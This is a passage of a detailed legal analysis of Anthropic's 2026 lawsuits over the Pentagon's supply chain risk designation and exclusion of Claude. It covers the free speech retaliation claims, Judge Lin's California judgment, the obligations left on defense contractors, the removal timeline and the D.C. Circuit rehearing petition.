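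Lin overstated this point when she wrote that the memorandum based the risk "principally" on Anthropic's public relations and conduct in the press. Michael listed the press third of four developments, after the contract terms and the supposed demand for an approval role. Lin also treated the government as having conceded that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the term, but this is uncertain. She relied on a court filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights," which may describe its distrust after the relationship had collapsed. The ultimatum of February 24 implied that accepting the term would be enough.

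The continued negotiations can support either side. The government argued that an agency trying to punish speech would not have kept negotiating with the speaker. Lin thought Michael was trying to close a deal by email while Hegseth and Trump punished the company in public. She thought the Pentagon might well have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after making an example of it.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised its concerns, so nobody can compare how he treated Anthropic with how he treated a company that refused in private.

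On this evidence, the Pentagon would very probably have stopped using Anthropic's model even if the company had stayed silent. It is less certain that the Pentagon would also have labeled the company a security risk and barred it from subcontracts, and Anthropic is challenging that exclusion, not the loss of the contract. The February 24 threat makes the government's answer more credible than Lin allowed, but if the evidence is close to even, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. In the extract in Reason, the majority does not require the government to prove what it would have done without the speech, presumably because the judges thought Anthropic had shown no link at all.

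### Whether the refusal was speech

The majority's conclusion also assumes that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was not protected speech. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because of that refusal, so if the First Amendment protects it, that finding would prove most of Anthropic's case.

*Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes Anthropic's claim as one of punishment for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its positions. Expressing a position is plainly speech, but it is less clear whether sticking to it by withholding permission to use a product also counts as speech.

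Anthropic relies mainly on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court stopped states from requiring public employees to pay fees to unions they had not joined. The Court reasoned that a union speaks on matters of public concern when it bargains with the government. Anthropic argues that its bargaining over weapons and surveillance was no less a matter of public concern. It adds that a public-benefit corporation, which has a social mission written into its charter, expresses that mission in the terms it offers. It also invokes the First Amendment right to petition the government, an argument that Lin found no need to decide.

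*Janus* supports protecting what Anthropic said in the negotiations. Lin relied on the case in rejecting the government's position that speech connected with a contract negotiation has no protection. But the Supreme Court decided whether workers had to subsidize a union's arguments, not whether a government must overlook a union's refusal to sign. A city can reject a union's wage demand without violating the union's freedom of speech.

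Anthropic's fallback argument is that the refusal was expressive conduct, like the flag burning that the Supreme Court protected in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989). *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) weighs against this argument. In that case, law schools had kept military recruiters away to protest the exclusion of openly gay people from the armed forces, and Congress threatened to cut off their universities' federal funds. The Court ruled for the government without dissent, holding that turning recruiters away was not expressive in itself because an observer would not understand the protest unless the school explained it. Similarly, an observer could not tell from a company's refusal of a license term alone whether the company objected on principle, feared lawsuits or wanted more money.

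Another line of cases limits the conditions that the government can attach to its funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal funds to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court explained that the government may decide what it pays for but may not use funding to control speech outside the funded program. The all-lawful-uses term is permitted under that rule because it would have let the Pentagon use Claude more freely without requiring Anthropic to praise autonomous weapons or stop criticizing them.

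Anthropic therefore has a much better claim for its explanations than for the refusal itself. It seems to recognize this. In its brief, it conceded that the First Amendment does not entitle a contractor to a contract or to its preferred terms, and it told the panel that the judges did not need to decide whether all negotiations with the government count as speech.

### The rules for government contractors

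The government sometimes wins even when it acted against a contractor because of the contractor's speech. The rule began with a public employee case, *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court sided with the teacher only after weighing his right to speak on public matters against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently. The Court extended this balancing to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a Kansas trash hauler said he had lost his county contract for criticizing the commissioners.

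Balancing usually helps the government, since the military has a strong interest in suppliers it can work with. Lin held that the balancing test did not apply. She reasoned that the government acts as a customer when it ends a contract, but uses its power to govern when it orders all agencies and private contractors to shun a company. The government's lawyer conceded at the July 30 hearing that the test applies only to decisions about contractual relationships, according to Parloff's (2026) live coverage, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin added that Anthropic would win even with balancing, because the government's security concerns did not justify such sweeping measures.

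She also cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun rights group had accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers to drop it because of its views, and a unanimous Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. The Court reasoned that the regulator could not avoid First Amendment limits by targeting the group's business relationships instead of its speech.

The government would have a better argument for balancing in the D.C. Circuit. The exclusion there covers only the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much closer to what an ordinary customer controls. But an ordinary customer does not declare a supplier a national security risk or make it ineligible for future work. The majority did not have to decide whether balancing applied, because it found that speech did not cause the exclusion.

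The America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government, accepts that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business," but argues that Lin's judgment gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier of critical AI. In court, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

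### The question that Henderson left open

Only two of the D.C. Circuit's judges have taken a position on whether the exclusion was retaliation. Henderson did not decide the question, because judges usually avoid a constitutional issue when they can decide the case on a statute alone.

If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, it could likewise strike down the exclusion without addressing free speech. If it preferred the majority's reading, it would have to decide the retaliation claim unless it ruled for Anthropic on other grounds, and it is unclear how Henderson would vote on that claim. The other judges would not need to defer to the panel's view of the evidence, because Katsas and Rao heard no witnesses and inferred Hegseth's motive from the same documents that the full court would read.

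## What the California judgment changes and what remains banned

Anthropic could win in California and lose in Washington because the two courts reviewed different government actions, and neither court reviews the other's decisions. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 exclusion, so Judge Lin could not lift Anthropic's. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on that exclusion did not affect her judgment.

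Emil Michael has stressed this division since March. Hours after Lin's preliminary injunction, he posted that her order contained "dozens of factual errors" and that the designation remained "in full force and effect" under section 4713, according to Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site. The designation did remain in effect under that section.

In September he called the D.C. Circuit case the more important of the two, partly because it was before a higher court (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An appeals court ranks above a trial court, but appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit. A better reason to consider the D.C. Circuit case more important is that section 4713 covers ordinary office software as well as national security systems.

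### What Judge Lin ordered

Anthropic brought five claims. The judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided them as follows:

- **Free speech:** Anthropic won, because Lin found that the government had retaliated against it.
- **Due process:** Anthropic won, because the government had not heard from it first.
- **The section 3252 designation and Hegseth's social media directive:** Anthropic won. Lin held that the company did not fit the older law's definition of a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors all dealings with Anthropic, which she called a "secondary boycott."
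- **Other agencies' orders to stop using Claude:** Anthropic won against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, and lost against the rest.
- **The president's power to give the order:** Anthropic lost.

One of the broken rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it himself. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization. Lin replied that nobody had amended the regulations.

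The claim about other agencies relied on a federal law that forbids an agency to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. The agencies said they had only been doing "internal IT housekeeping." Lin rejected that argument for eight of them, including the Treasury and the State Department, because they had cut Anthropic off in response to Trump's post. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on this claim because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision, but they lost on the two constitutional claims.

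Anthropic's last claim was that no statute or constitutional power allowed Trump to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin ruled against the company on this claim, finding that it had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a complaint that a president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. The loss made little difference to Anthropic, since Lin blocked the order anyway as retaliation. But she did not settle whether a president could give the same order about another company for reasons unrelated to its speech.

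The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because the errors in that case were procedural, whereas the Pentagon had no power to designate Anthropic under section 3252. Her preliminary injunction had also been in place for five months, and the government had not shown that it caused any harm.

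Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive, and added a permanent injunction because setting them aside would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order. The injunction applies to the agencies but not to Trump, because he was not a defendant. Lin never required the Pentagon to use Claude. The final order permanently blocks the measures but lets the Pentagon choose its own vendors, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

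### The government's appeal

The government did not ask for an emergency stay when it appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April. The Ninth Circuit paused that appeal because the D.C. Circuit's decision might "narrow the issues" it would have to decide, as MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported.

That appeal has since lost most of its purpose, because Lin's final judgment replaced the preliminary injunction. To challenge the judgment, the government had to file a new appeal, normally within 60 days, which meant by late October, or early November if the period ran from the separate order on remedies. By early December there was no public report of a new appeal or of a Ninth Circuit order suspending the judgment. Lin had refused to pause the judgment for even seven days, so it appears to be fully in force.

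If the government appealed in time and wins, the section 3252 designation could come back. If it let the deadline pass, it will have great difficulty reopening the case. It may have skipped the appeal because it decided that the section 4713 exclusion gave the Pentagon what it needed.

### Which restrictions are in force

| Government action in 2026 | Whom it binds | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
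| Trump's order of February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies | No; Lin's injunction forbids the agencies that acted on it to carry it out |
| Hegseth's directive of February 27 against any commercial dealings with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military | No; Lin set it aside |
| Section 3252 designation of March 3 | The Pentagon and its suppliers, for national security systems | No; Lin set it aside |
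| Section 4713 exclusion of March 3 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Yes; the D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25 |

Lin's judgment makes little difference to Anthropic's sales to the military but matters a great deal elsewhere. Civilian agencies may use Claude again, although none has to. Hegseth's directive was a more serious threat to the company. Read literally, it would have barred Amazon and Google from dealing with Anthropic, because both hold military cloud contracts. Both sell access to Claude and have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

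The Pentagon's surviving exclusion could still lead to a government-wide one under FASCSA, which Lin's judgment does not affect.

### What contractors may still do

The exclusion plainly covers, for example, a company that sells the Army a planning tool that sends questions to Claude. The company must replace Claude with another model or stop supplying the tool. It must also check the components it buys, because a subcontractor may use Claude in its software without disclosing it. Palantir had to replace Claude in the Maven Smart System, a military platform for analyzing intelligence. Michael told reporters on September 10 that Maven had moved to other models "months ago," according to Vincent.

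A second company builds radar parts that contain no AI, but its engineers use Claude to summarize meetings and check code for the Pentagon job. The Pentagon treats this as forbidden too. Its March removal memorandum applied the prohibition to all defense contracts. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported after the April stay ruling that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

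The legal basis is weaker here. Section 4713 allows an agency to keep a supplier out of subcontracts, and a general Claude subscription that the radar company bought for its whole staff does not look much like a subcontract for one job. But the statute's list of covered products includes services with "embedded or incidental information technology," which favors the Pentagon. Few contractors will want to test the point, since they would risk their own contracts.

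Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on products containing work that Anthropic's models had helped produce. If Claude wrote part of a program last year and the finished program never contacts the model, Claude cannot refuse anything when a soldier runs it. Removing that code would therefore not reduce the risk that the D.C. Circuit relied on.

The third company has a Pentagon contract but uses Claude only to answer questions from customers of its civilian business. The exclusion does not forbid this, but Hegseth's February directive did, and that was the first version of the ban that many contractors heard about. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a bulletin from the law firm Taft, quoted the directive's ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

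Even so, after the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Eliminating them would go further than the exclusion requires. The advice is about managing risk, and a contractor that keeps its military and civilian work apart can reasonably reject it.

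Contractors have reason to be cautious mainly because of the paperwork. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that the Pentagon told contracting officers to notify contractors within 30 days and required the contractors to certify full compliance by the removal deadline. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false certification to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. A company whose engineers use the same laptops for military and civilian projects may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that nobody used it for military work.

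Some military offices also worded their demands more broadly than the exclusion. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find and remove every use of Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems. Breaking Defense obtained the memorandum, but its article *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) described the ban as limited to defense contracts. A contractor with a separate civilian business would have good reason to ask the laboratory whether the request covers the systems used for that business.

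### What happened to the removal deadline

The 180 days that the Pentagon allowed on March 6 would have ended on September 2. But on April 2, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued a second memorandum that restarted the count, moving the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense found the two documents almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk."

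The Pentagon did not explain the change. The most likely reason is Lin's March 26 injunction, which blocked the section 3252 designation but left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers. A memorandum that ordered the removal without repeating the accusation would have been easier to defend. That would also explain why Lin's later finding against the March memorandum did not stop the work.

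The orders passed slowly down the ranks, and the Air Force did not issue its own until May 21. The research laboratory then gave its contractors until August 1 to report their use of Anthropic's products and until September 1 to remove them, so it would have time to process the results before the department's deadline.

Under the original memorandum, officials had to start with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. Only the chief information officer could grant exemptions beyond the deadline, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it granted any. Michael did not mention exemptions in the remarks that Vincent reported in September.

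Michael said then that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. That would mean the Pentagon missed its first deadline. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a South Korean news story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced," with no effect on operations, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

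These accounts agree that the removal is largely complete. It is less clear that the removal was painless, since Michael and Sankar both have reasons to say it was. Michael said troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better," but gave no measurements. One unnamed official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That difference mostly reflects the limits of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, where the official could not build AI agents, rather than which company has the better model.

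It is also unclear whether the removal extended to the National Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

If Anthropic won, contractors could use Claude on Pentagon jobs again and the company could compete for contracts, but the Pentagon could keep the models it now has. Breaking Defense suggested in July that a defeat for the government could force agencies and contractors to undo much of the work of replacing Claude, but a court would probably not go that far. A return to Claude also becomes less likely the longer the replacements run without trouble.

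### What Anthropic says it could lose

Besides giving its multibillion-dollar estimate for 2026, Anthropic told Lin that its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent if all the restrictions stood. Both are the company's own predictions, although Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them.

There was some evidence that the government's actions had damaged Anthropic before Lin's March injunction. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since, and Lin answered that her injunction had been protecting the company. Her answer is fair for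 the wider bans, but the injunction never protected Anthropic from the section 4713 exclusion.

None of these figures shows the cost of that exclusion alone. The canceled Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, a small part of the billions in Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic also loses what contractors would have spent on Claude for Pentagon work, and sales to contractors that follow the cautious advice and drop Claude altogether. That last loss could be the largest and is the hardest to measure. Lin still relied on the original estimate in the August judgment, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer one.

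### Why the rehearing petition does not suspend the exclusion

A petition for rehearing automatically delays the court's mandate, the formal order that puts a decision into effect, until the judges have dealt with the petition. When a court has struck down a government action, that delay can keep the action in force for months. Here the panel ruled against Anthropic, so the delay changes nothing in practice. The exclusion was in force before September 25 and remains in force.

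Anthropic would need a stay to suspend it, and the panel refused one on April 8. The panel's concern about forcing an unwanted supplier on the Pentagon is weaker now, because the Pentagon has replaced Claude and a stay would not require it to switch back. But Anthropic must also show that it will probably win, which is difficult because in September the panel ruled against it on every claim.

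## When the full court rehears a case and what could follow

Anthropic's petition asked for two kinds of rehearing. Panel rehearing would return the case to Henderson, Katsas and Rao so that they could fix a mistake. Rehearing en banc would put it before all the active judges, who can overrule the panel and also the court's earlier decisions, which a panel has to follow.

Panel rehearing is the less likely of the two. A party asking for it must identify a point of law or fact that the panel "overlooked or misapprehended," and Anthropic mostly objects to reasoning that the majority adopted deliberately. Henderson already agrees that the exclusion was unlawful, so the company needs only one more vote, but it would have to come from Katsas or Rao. They are more likely to amend the opinion without changing the result, for example by softening the statement that a failed challenge removes the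 harm of having had no earlier hearing. A narrower opinion might make their colleagues less inclined to rehear the case.

### From the petition to a vote

Rule 40 of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* governs both kinds of rehearing. The losing party normally has 14 days after the judgment to file, but 45 days in a civil case involving a federal agency. Anthropic filed on the 18th day, well before its deadline of November 9. The request for the full court then goes through these steps:

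1. The active judges receive the petition. The government may not answer it unless the court asks for a response.
2. If the judges are seriously considering rehearing, they request a response. Under Rule 40, the court ordinarily does not grant a petition without one.
3. Any active judge may call for a vote. If nobody does, the petition fails.
4. A majority of the active judges who are not disqualified must vote in favor. If all eleven take part, Anthropic needs six votes.
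5. The court issues an order, often without giving reasons. The two sides do not argue in person over whether the court should take the case.

The judges have no deadline for ruling on Anthropic's petition. In a recent case about mass layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the employees' union petitioned for rehearing on September 29, 2025, according to Orrick's *CFPB union files its petition for rehearing en banc in appellate court* (2025). The court granted that petition 79 days later. At that pace, Anthropic would get its answer around December 31. Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case was still pending in mid-November, and by early December no outlet had reported that the court had requested a response or ruled on the petition.

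Most petitions fail. The D.C. Circuit decides hundreds of cases a year, but the Federal Election Commission case it agreed to rehear in January 2025 was its first en banc rehearing since 2021, according to Law360's *En Banc DC Circ. Eyes Court Power Over FEC*. The full court has sat more often since then, mainly in disputes over the Trump administration's actions. Notice & Comment described full-court review of panels' emergency rulings as "extremely rare" before this administration. The long-run odds therefore understate Anthropic's chances, though the judges are usually reluctant to rehear cases.

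### Whether the ruling conflicts with other decisions

A petition for rehearing en banc must claim that the panel's decision conflicts with the court's own precedents, a Supreme Court decision or an "authoritative decision" of another federal appeals court, or that the case raises a question of "exceptional importance." According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic claims that the case raises such a question and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, D.C. Circuit precedent and the California judgment.

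Anthropic's best claim of conflict is with the D.C. Circuit's own due process cases. It argues that the government must show a "particularized need" before postponing a hearing, a phrase from the court's 2001 decision on an Iranian opposition group. The majority can answer that it followed that decision and found that a military conflict created a need for speed. Judges often see this kind of dispute as one about how to apply a rule, which is a weaker reason for rehearing than a dispute about what the rule is.

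The conflict over harmless error is sharper. The earlier panel in *Hesai* was much less willing than the *Anthropic* majority to excuse a missing hearing. The government could distinguish the cases, since Anthropic was at least heard afterward. But in the next such case, the supplier would cite *Hesai* and the government would cite *Anthropic*. When two panels disagree, the D.C. Circuit normally follows the earlier decision, and only the full court can choose the later one. Judge Garcia, who wrote *Hesai*, will have a vote on the petition.

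The claimed conflict with the Supreme Court is harder to establish. Katsas and Rao read the evidence in the Pentagon's favor, but they did not announce a rule contrary to the census case or to *Mt. Healthy*, the leading case on mixed motives. Even if they misjudged the evidence, that looks like an error in one case, and the full court does not usually rehear cases to correct such errors.

Disagreement with Judge Lin does not count as a conflict, because Rule 40 refers only to other appeals courts and she sits on a trial court. If the Ninth Circuit upheld her finding of retaliation, Anthropic could claim a conflict on free speech. It could not claim one on the meaning of section 4713, because no other appeals court may review an exclusion under that law.

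### Whether the case is exceptionally important

Rule 40 does not define exceptional importance. Judges tend to consider how many people a ruling affects, how often the issue will come up and whether another court could correct a mistake. Anthropic has a strong argument on the last point. If the panel misread section 4713, no other appeals court will be able to read it differently, so only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can change the result. The definition also covers every supplier of information technology to federal agencies.

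The D.C. Circuit panel helped Anthropic on this point in April by calling the legal questions novel and difficult. It gave two examples: what counts as a supply chain risk, and what counts as an urgent national security interest that justifies skipping the usual procedure. In September the majority answered the first question but avoided the second under the statute by treating any error as harmless. A judge could take that as a reason to settle both questions now, or to wait for a case in which the answer on urgency would change the outcome.

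On October 20, former CIA Director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching. The federal rules give outsiders seven days after a petition to file in support of it, which explains the date. In the D.C. Circuit, they also need the court's invitation.

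The same groups had filed briefs before the panel, where fifteen briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon. The judges will learn little from their return, though it is notable that Panetta, a former secretary of defense, wants the courts to limit the department's power. The theologians' argument does not bear on any of the grounds in Rule 40, though it may be a good reason to admire the two restrictions.

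### The case against rehearing

The government has not publicly answered the petition. The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation, Bot Mutiny reported. But the majority opinion and the government's earlier arguments suggest how the government would respond.

The government could first argue against rehearing on the ground that few suppliers will match the facts on which the D.C. Circuit majority relied, such as the restrictions built into Claude and the dispute over an operation abroad. Later panels could limit the ruling to AI models whose makers restrict them, and the full court could step in if an agency used section 4713 against an ordinary software company. But the majority's definition of "manipulate" does not depend on any of those facts. Contractors also have to decide now whether to resist the Pentagon's terms, and a company that gives in will never bring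 the case that would let a court narrow or revisit the ruling.

Deference to the military may matter more. A judge who prefers Henderson's reading of the statute might still hesitate to overrule a defense secretary about which AI systems troops should depend on. That concern is weaker now that the Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. But the replacement also leaves Anthropic with less to gain, so the government can argue that the case is no longer worth the effort.

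Judges consider how much work a rehearing takes. Eleven of them have to prepare the case, and the parties have to write new briefs. The court may also split into several opinions that leave the law less clear than before. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2024), rehearing en banc "is not favored." Judges regularly vote against rehearing decisions they think are wrong because they believe a court of eleven cannot recheck everything its panels do.

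Winning the due process claim might get Anthropic only the kind of hearing it has already had, so judges who care mainly about procedure may doubt that a long rehearing would change anything. The statutory claim is better suited to the full court, because winning it would mean Hegseth had no power under section 4713 to exclude Anthropic for its openly stated restrictions, however many hearings he held.

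### Earlier reversals of rulings for the executive

Morse predicts that the court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. These three fit that pattern:

| Case | What the panel decided | What the full court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2020) | The House of Representatives could not sue to make a former White House counsel testify | Held 7–2 that the House had standing to sue, and returned the other issues to the panel |
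| *In re Flynn* (2020) | A trial judge had to dismiss the criminal case against Trump's former national security adviser, as the Justice Department wanted | Refused 8–2 to order the dismissal |
| *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2025) | Climate groups lost a court order protecting billions of dollars in federal grants | Threw out the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case |

*Climate United* is the closest parallel in one respect, because Katsas and Rao formed the majority there too, as they did in the CFPB case. The CFPB panel lifted an order protecting more than 1,400 jobs, ruling that the employment claims belonged in a separate review system for federal workers, according to Law360's *En Banc Rehearing Granted After Split D.C. Circuit Rules On CFPB Firings* (2026). The full court vacated that decision on December 17, 2025, and kept the trial judge's order in effect except for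 a portion already on hold, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction* (2025).

The full D.C. Circuit agreed on June 22 to rehear *In re Trump* (2026), a dispute over a trial judge's inquiry into whether officials had defied his orders about deportation flights. It vacated a panel's April order in the administration's favor. If the full court kept to its timetable, it heard the case four days after the Anthropic ruling.

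In one way, Anthropic's chances are better than the older cases suggest. Henderson sided with the executive in both *McGahn* and *Flynn*, first on the panel and then in dissent from the full court. In Anthropic's case, she dissented from the panel's ruling for the Pentagon. An objection from one of the court's most conservative judges gives her colleagues more reason to look closely at that ruling.

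In other ways the cases are poor guides. They mostly concerned the power of courts and Congress to hold the executive to account, and a judge may be quicker to protect those institutions than a company's sales. None of the three depended on a military judgment about the safety of a product. A list of reversals also leaves out the rulings for the executive that the full court let stand.

One omitted case, *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025), is especially relevant because it was a free speech case with the same two judges, Katsas and Rao, in the majority. They let the White House keep the news agency's reporters out of the Oval Office and other small spaces while an appeal continued. A trial judge had found that the government was punishing the agency for refusing to adopt the name "Gulf of America." In July 2025 the full court declined to intervene. The panel's ruling was an emergency ruling,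 not a final one, so judges could leave it in place without approving of it.

The full court also ruled partly for the government in May 2025 over cuts at Voice of America and related broadcasters. It left in place part of a ruling for the government, and the administration meanwhile fired 600 of Voice of America's contractors, Lawfare reported. Six days later, in two related cases, the court vacated the panel's order that had favored the government.

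With those cases included, the record is still more favorable to Anthropic than the usual statistics, but it supports a prediction closer to even odds than to the confident one suggested by the three reversals alone.

### Who the judges are

The court's June order in *In re Trump* lists eleven active judges. Seven of them are appointees of Democratic presidents.

| Appointing president | Judges |
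|---|---|
| George H.W. Bush | Karen LeCraft Henderson |
| Barack Obama | Sri Srinivasan (chief judge), Patricia Millett, Cornelia Pillard, Robert Wilkins |
| Donald Trump | Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao, Justin Walker |
| Joe Biden | J. Michelle Childs, Florence Pan, Bradley Garcia |

Anthropic could therefore lose one of the seven Democratic appointees and still have six votes. If Henderson also voted for rehearing, it could lose two. The court split exactly along party lines in April 2025 when, as Fox News reported, it voted 7–4 to restore two federal board members whom Trump had fired, overturning a panel ruling for the administration.

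Anthropic's panel did not split along party lines. All three judges were Republican appointees, as giga.law's *Appeals Court Hears Pentagon's Case Against Anthropic* noted before the ruling, and one sided with the company. Democratic appointees also sometimes side with the government on security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), Chief Judge Srinivasan joined two Republican appointees in upholding a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. That law was easier to defend than Anthropic's exclusion because it came from Congress and concerned a foreign adversary, but his vote shows that he takes security risks seriously even when speech is at stake.

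Henderson's vote is not certain either. She thinks the majority was wrong, but she may not think the full court should spend its time on the case.

The same judges have turned the government down as well. In the D.C. Circuit's *Shira Perlmutter v. Todd Blanche* (2025), they refused to reconsider an order that let the head of the Copyright Office keep working after Trump tried to remove her. That December they refused the administration again, in a case about disclosures from DOGE, the government's cost-cutting office, according to Law360's *Rehearing Denied After DOGE Discovery Mandamus Petition Partially Granted* (2025). Nearly everyone who asks for rehearing loses, which is a simpler explanation for the administration's two losses than partisanship.

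### If the court takes the case

Granting the request would vacate the panel's judgment. Under the D.C. Circuit's rules, the panel's opinion ordinarily stays in place until the full court decides the case, but the judges can vacate the opinion too, as they did in the CFPB case.

A vote to rehear the case would not lift the exclusion. In the CFPB case and *In re Trump*, an earlier court order stayed in effect once the panel's decision was gone. Anthropic has no such order, because the panel refused to suspend the exclusion in April. The company could ask the full court for a stay, and a vote to rehear would make its chances look better than they did in April. But some judges might vote for rehearing because the case is important, without having decided who should win.

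The parties would then write new briefs and argue again. In the CFPB case, the court set argument for a date 69 days after it granted rehearing, and in *In re Trump*, 99 days after. If the court agreed at the end of December to rehear Anthropic's case, a similar timetable would put the argument in March or April 2027. The judges can move much faster, as they did in *Flynn*, where they heard argument 12 days after taking the case and ruled 20 days later.

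The full court could decide only what "supply chain risk" means and return the other issues to the panel, as it did in *McGahn*. That would have a drawback for Anthropic if it lost on the statute, because Katsas and Rao would then decide its remaining claims again. After the full court ruled for the House in *McGahn*, the panel ruled against the House again on a different ground. The full court agreed to rehear that decision too, but the two sides settled in 2021 before the rehearing.

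A victory for Anthropic would probably not end the case, since the government could go to the Supreme Court. The administration has had mixed results there. In May 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement of the two fired board members, undoing the effect of the full court's 7–4 vote. It later left the order protecting the copyright official in place, as Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now* reported. The justices might be especially willing to listen to the government on military procurement.

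### If the court refuses

If the judges deny the petition, the panel's ruling remains the law of the circuit, and the court normally issues its mandate seven days later. Anthropic would have 90 days from the denial to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. That period does not run from the September judgment, so the company did not use up any of it by going to the full court first. If the denial came on December 31, for example, the deadline would be March 31, 2027. A justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

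Four of the nine Supreme Court justices must vote to take a case, and the Court accepts only a small fraction of the thousands of petitions it receives. It most often chooses cases in which appeals courts disagree. Anthropic could not point to a disagreement over section 4713, because Congress sent all challenges under that section to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic would have to argue that the Supreme Court has more reason to step in because no other appeals court can consider the issue first. The justices sometimes accept that argument when one court has exclusive authority over a subject, but a clear disagreement between appeals courts is a more reliable basis for review.

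If Anthropic filed a petition in late March 2027 and the justices agreed to take the case, they would probably not hear it until the term that begins that October, and a decision could come as late as the summer of 2028. The exclusion would remain in force throughout unless a court suspended it or the Pentagon withdrew it.

### A Ninth Circuit ruling or a settlement

The California litigation could affect both routes if the government appealed Lin's judgment in time. A decision upholding her finding of retaliation would give Anthropic the disagreement between appeals courts that it now lacks, at least on free speech, though the government would answer that the two courts had reviewed different actions. A reversal would weaken Anthropic's free speech claim in Washington. It could also revive the section 3252 designation, which might keep the company shut out of national security systems even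 if it won in the D.C. Circuit.

The two sides could also settle, though there has been little public sign of it. In March, when the lawsuits began, Emil Michael said of a possible deal, "I don't think there's a scenario where this gets resolved in that way," according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026). At the time, the military still depended on Claude and the exclusion was only days old. The Pentagon now has other suppliers and a court victory, so it has less need to compromise. It may also have less to lose by lifting the exclusion, since it could keep buying from Anthropic's competitors.

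The timing of a settlement would matter to other contractors. If the parties settled while the petition was pending, the panel's reading of section 4713 would probably survive, because the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994) that a losing party who settles is not ordinarily entitled to have the ruling vacated. Anthropic could return to the Pentagon's supply chain while every other technology company remained subject to the precedent. If the parties settled after the full court took the case, the panel's judgment would already have been vacated, and the government would have a harder time relying on the ruling against the next supplier. The Pentagon therefore has some reason to settle before the court grants rehearing if it expects to lose afterward.
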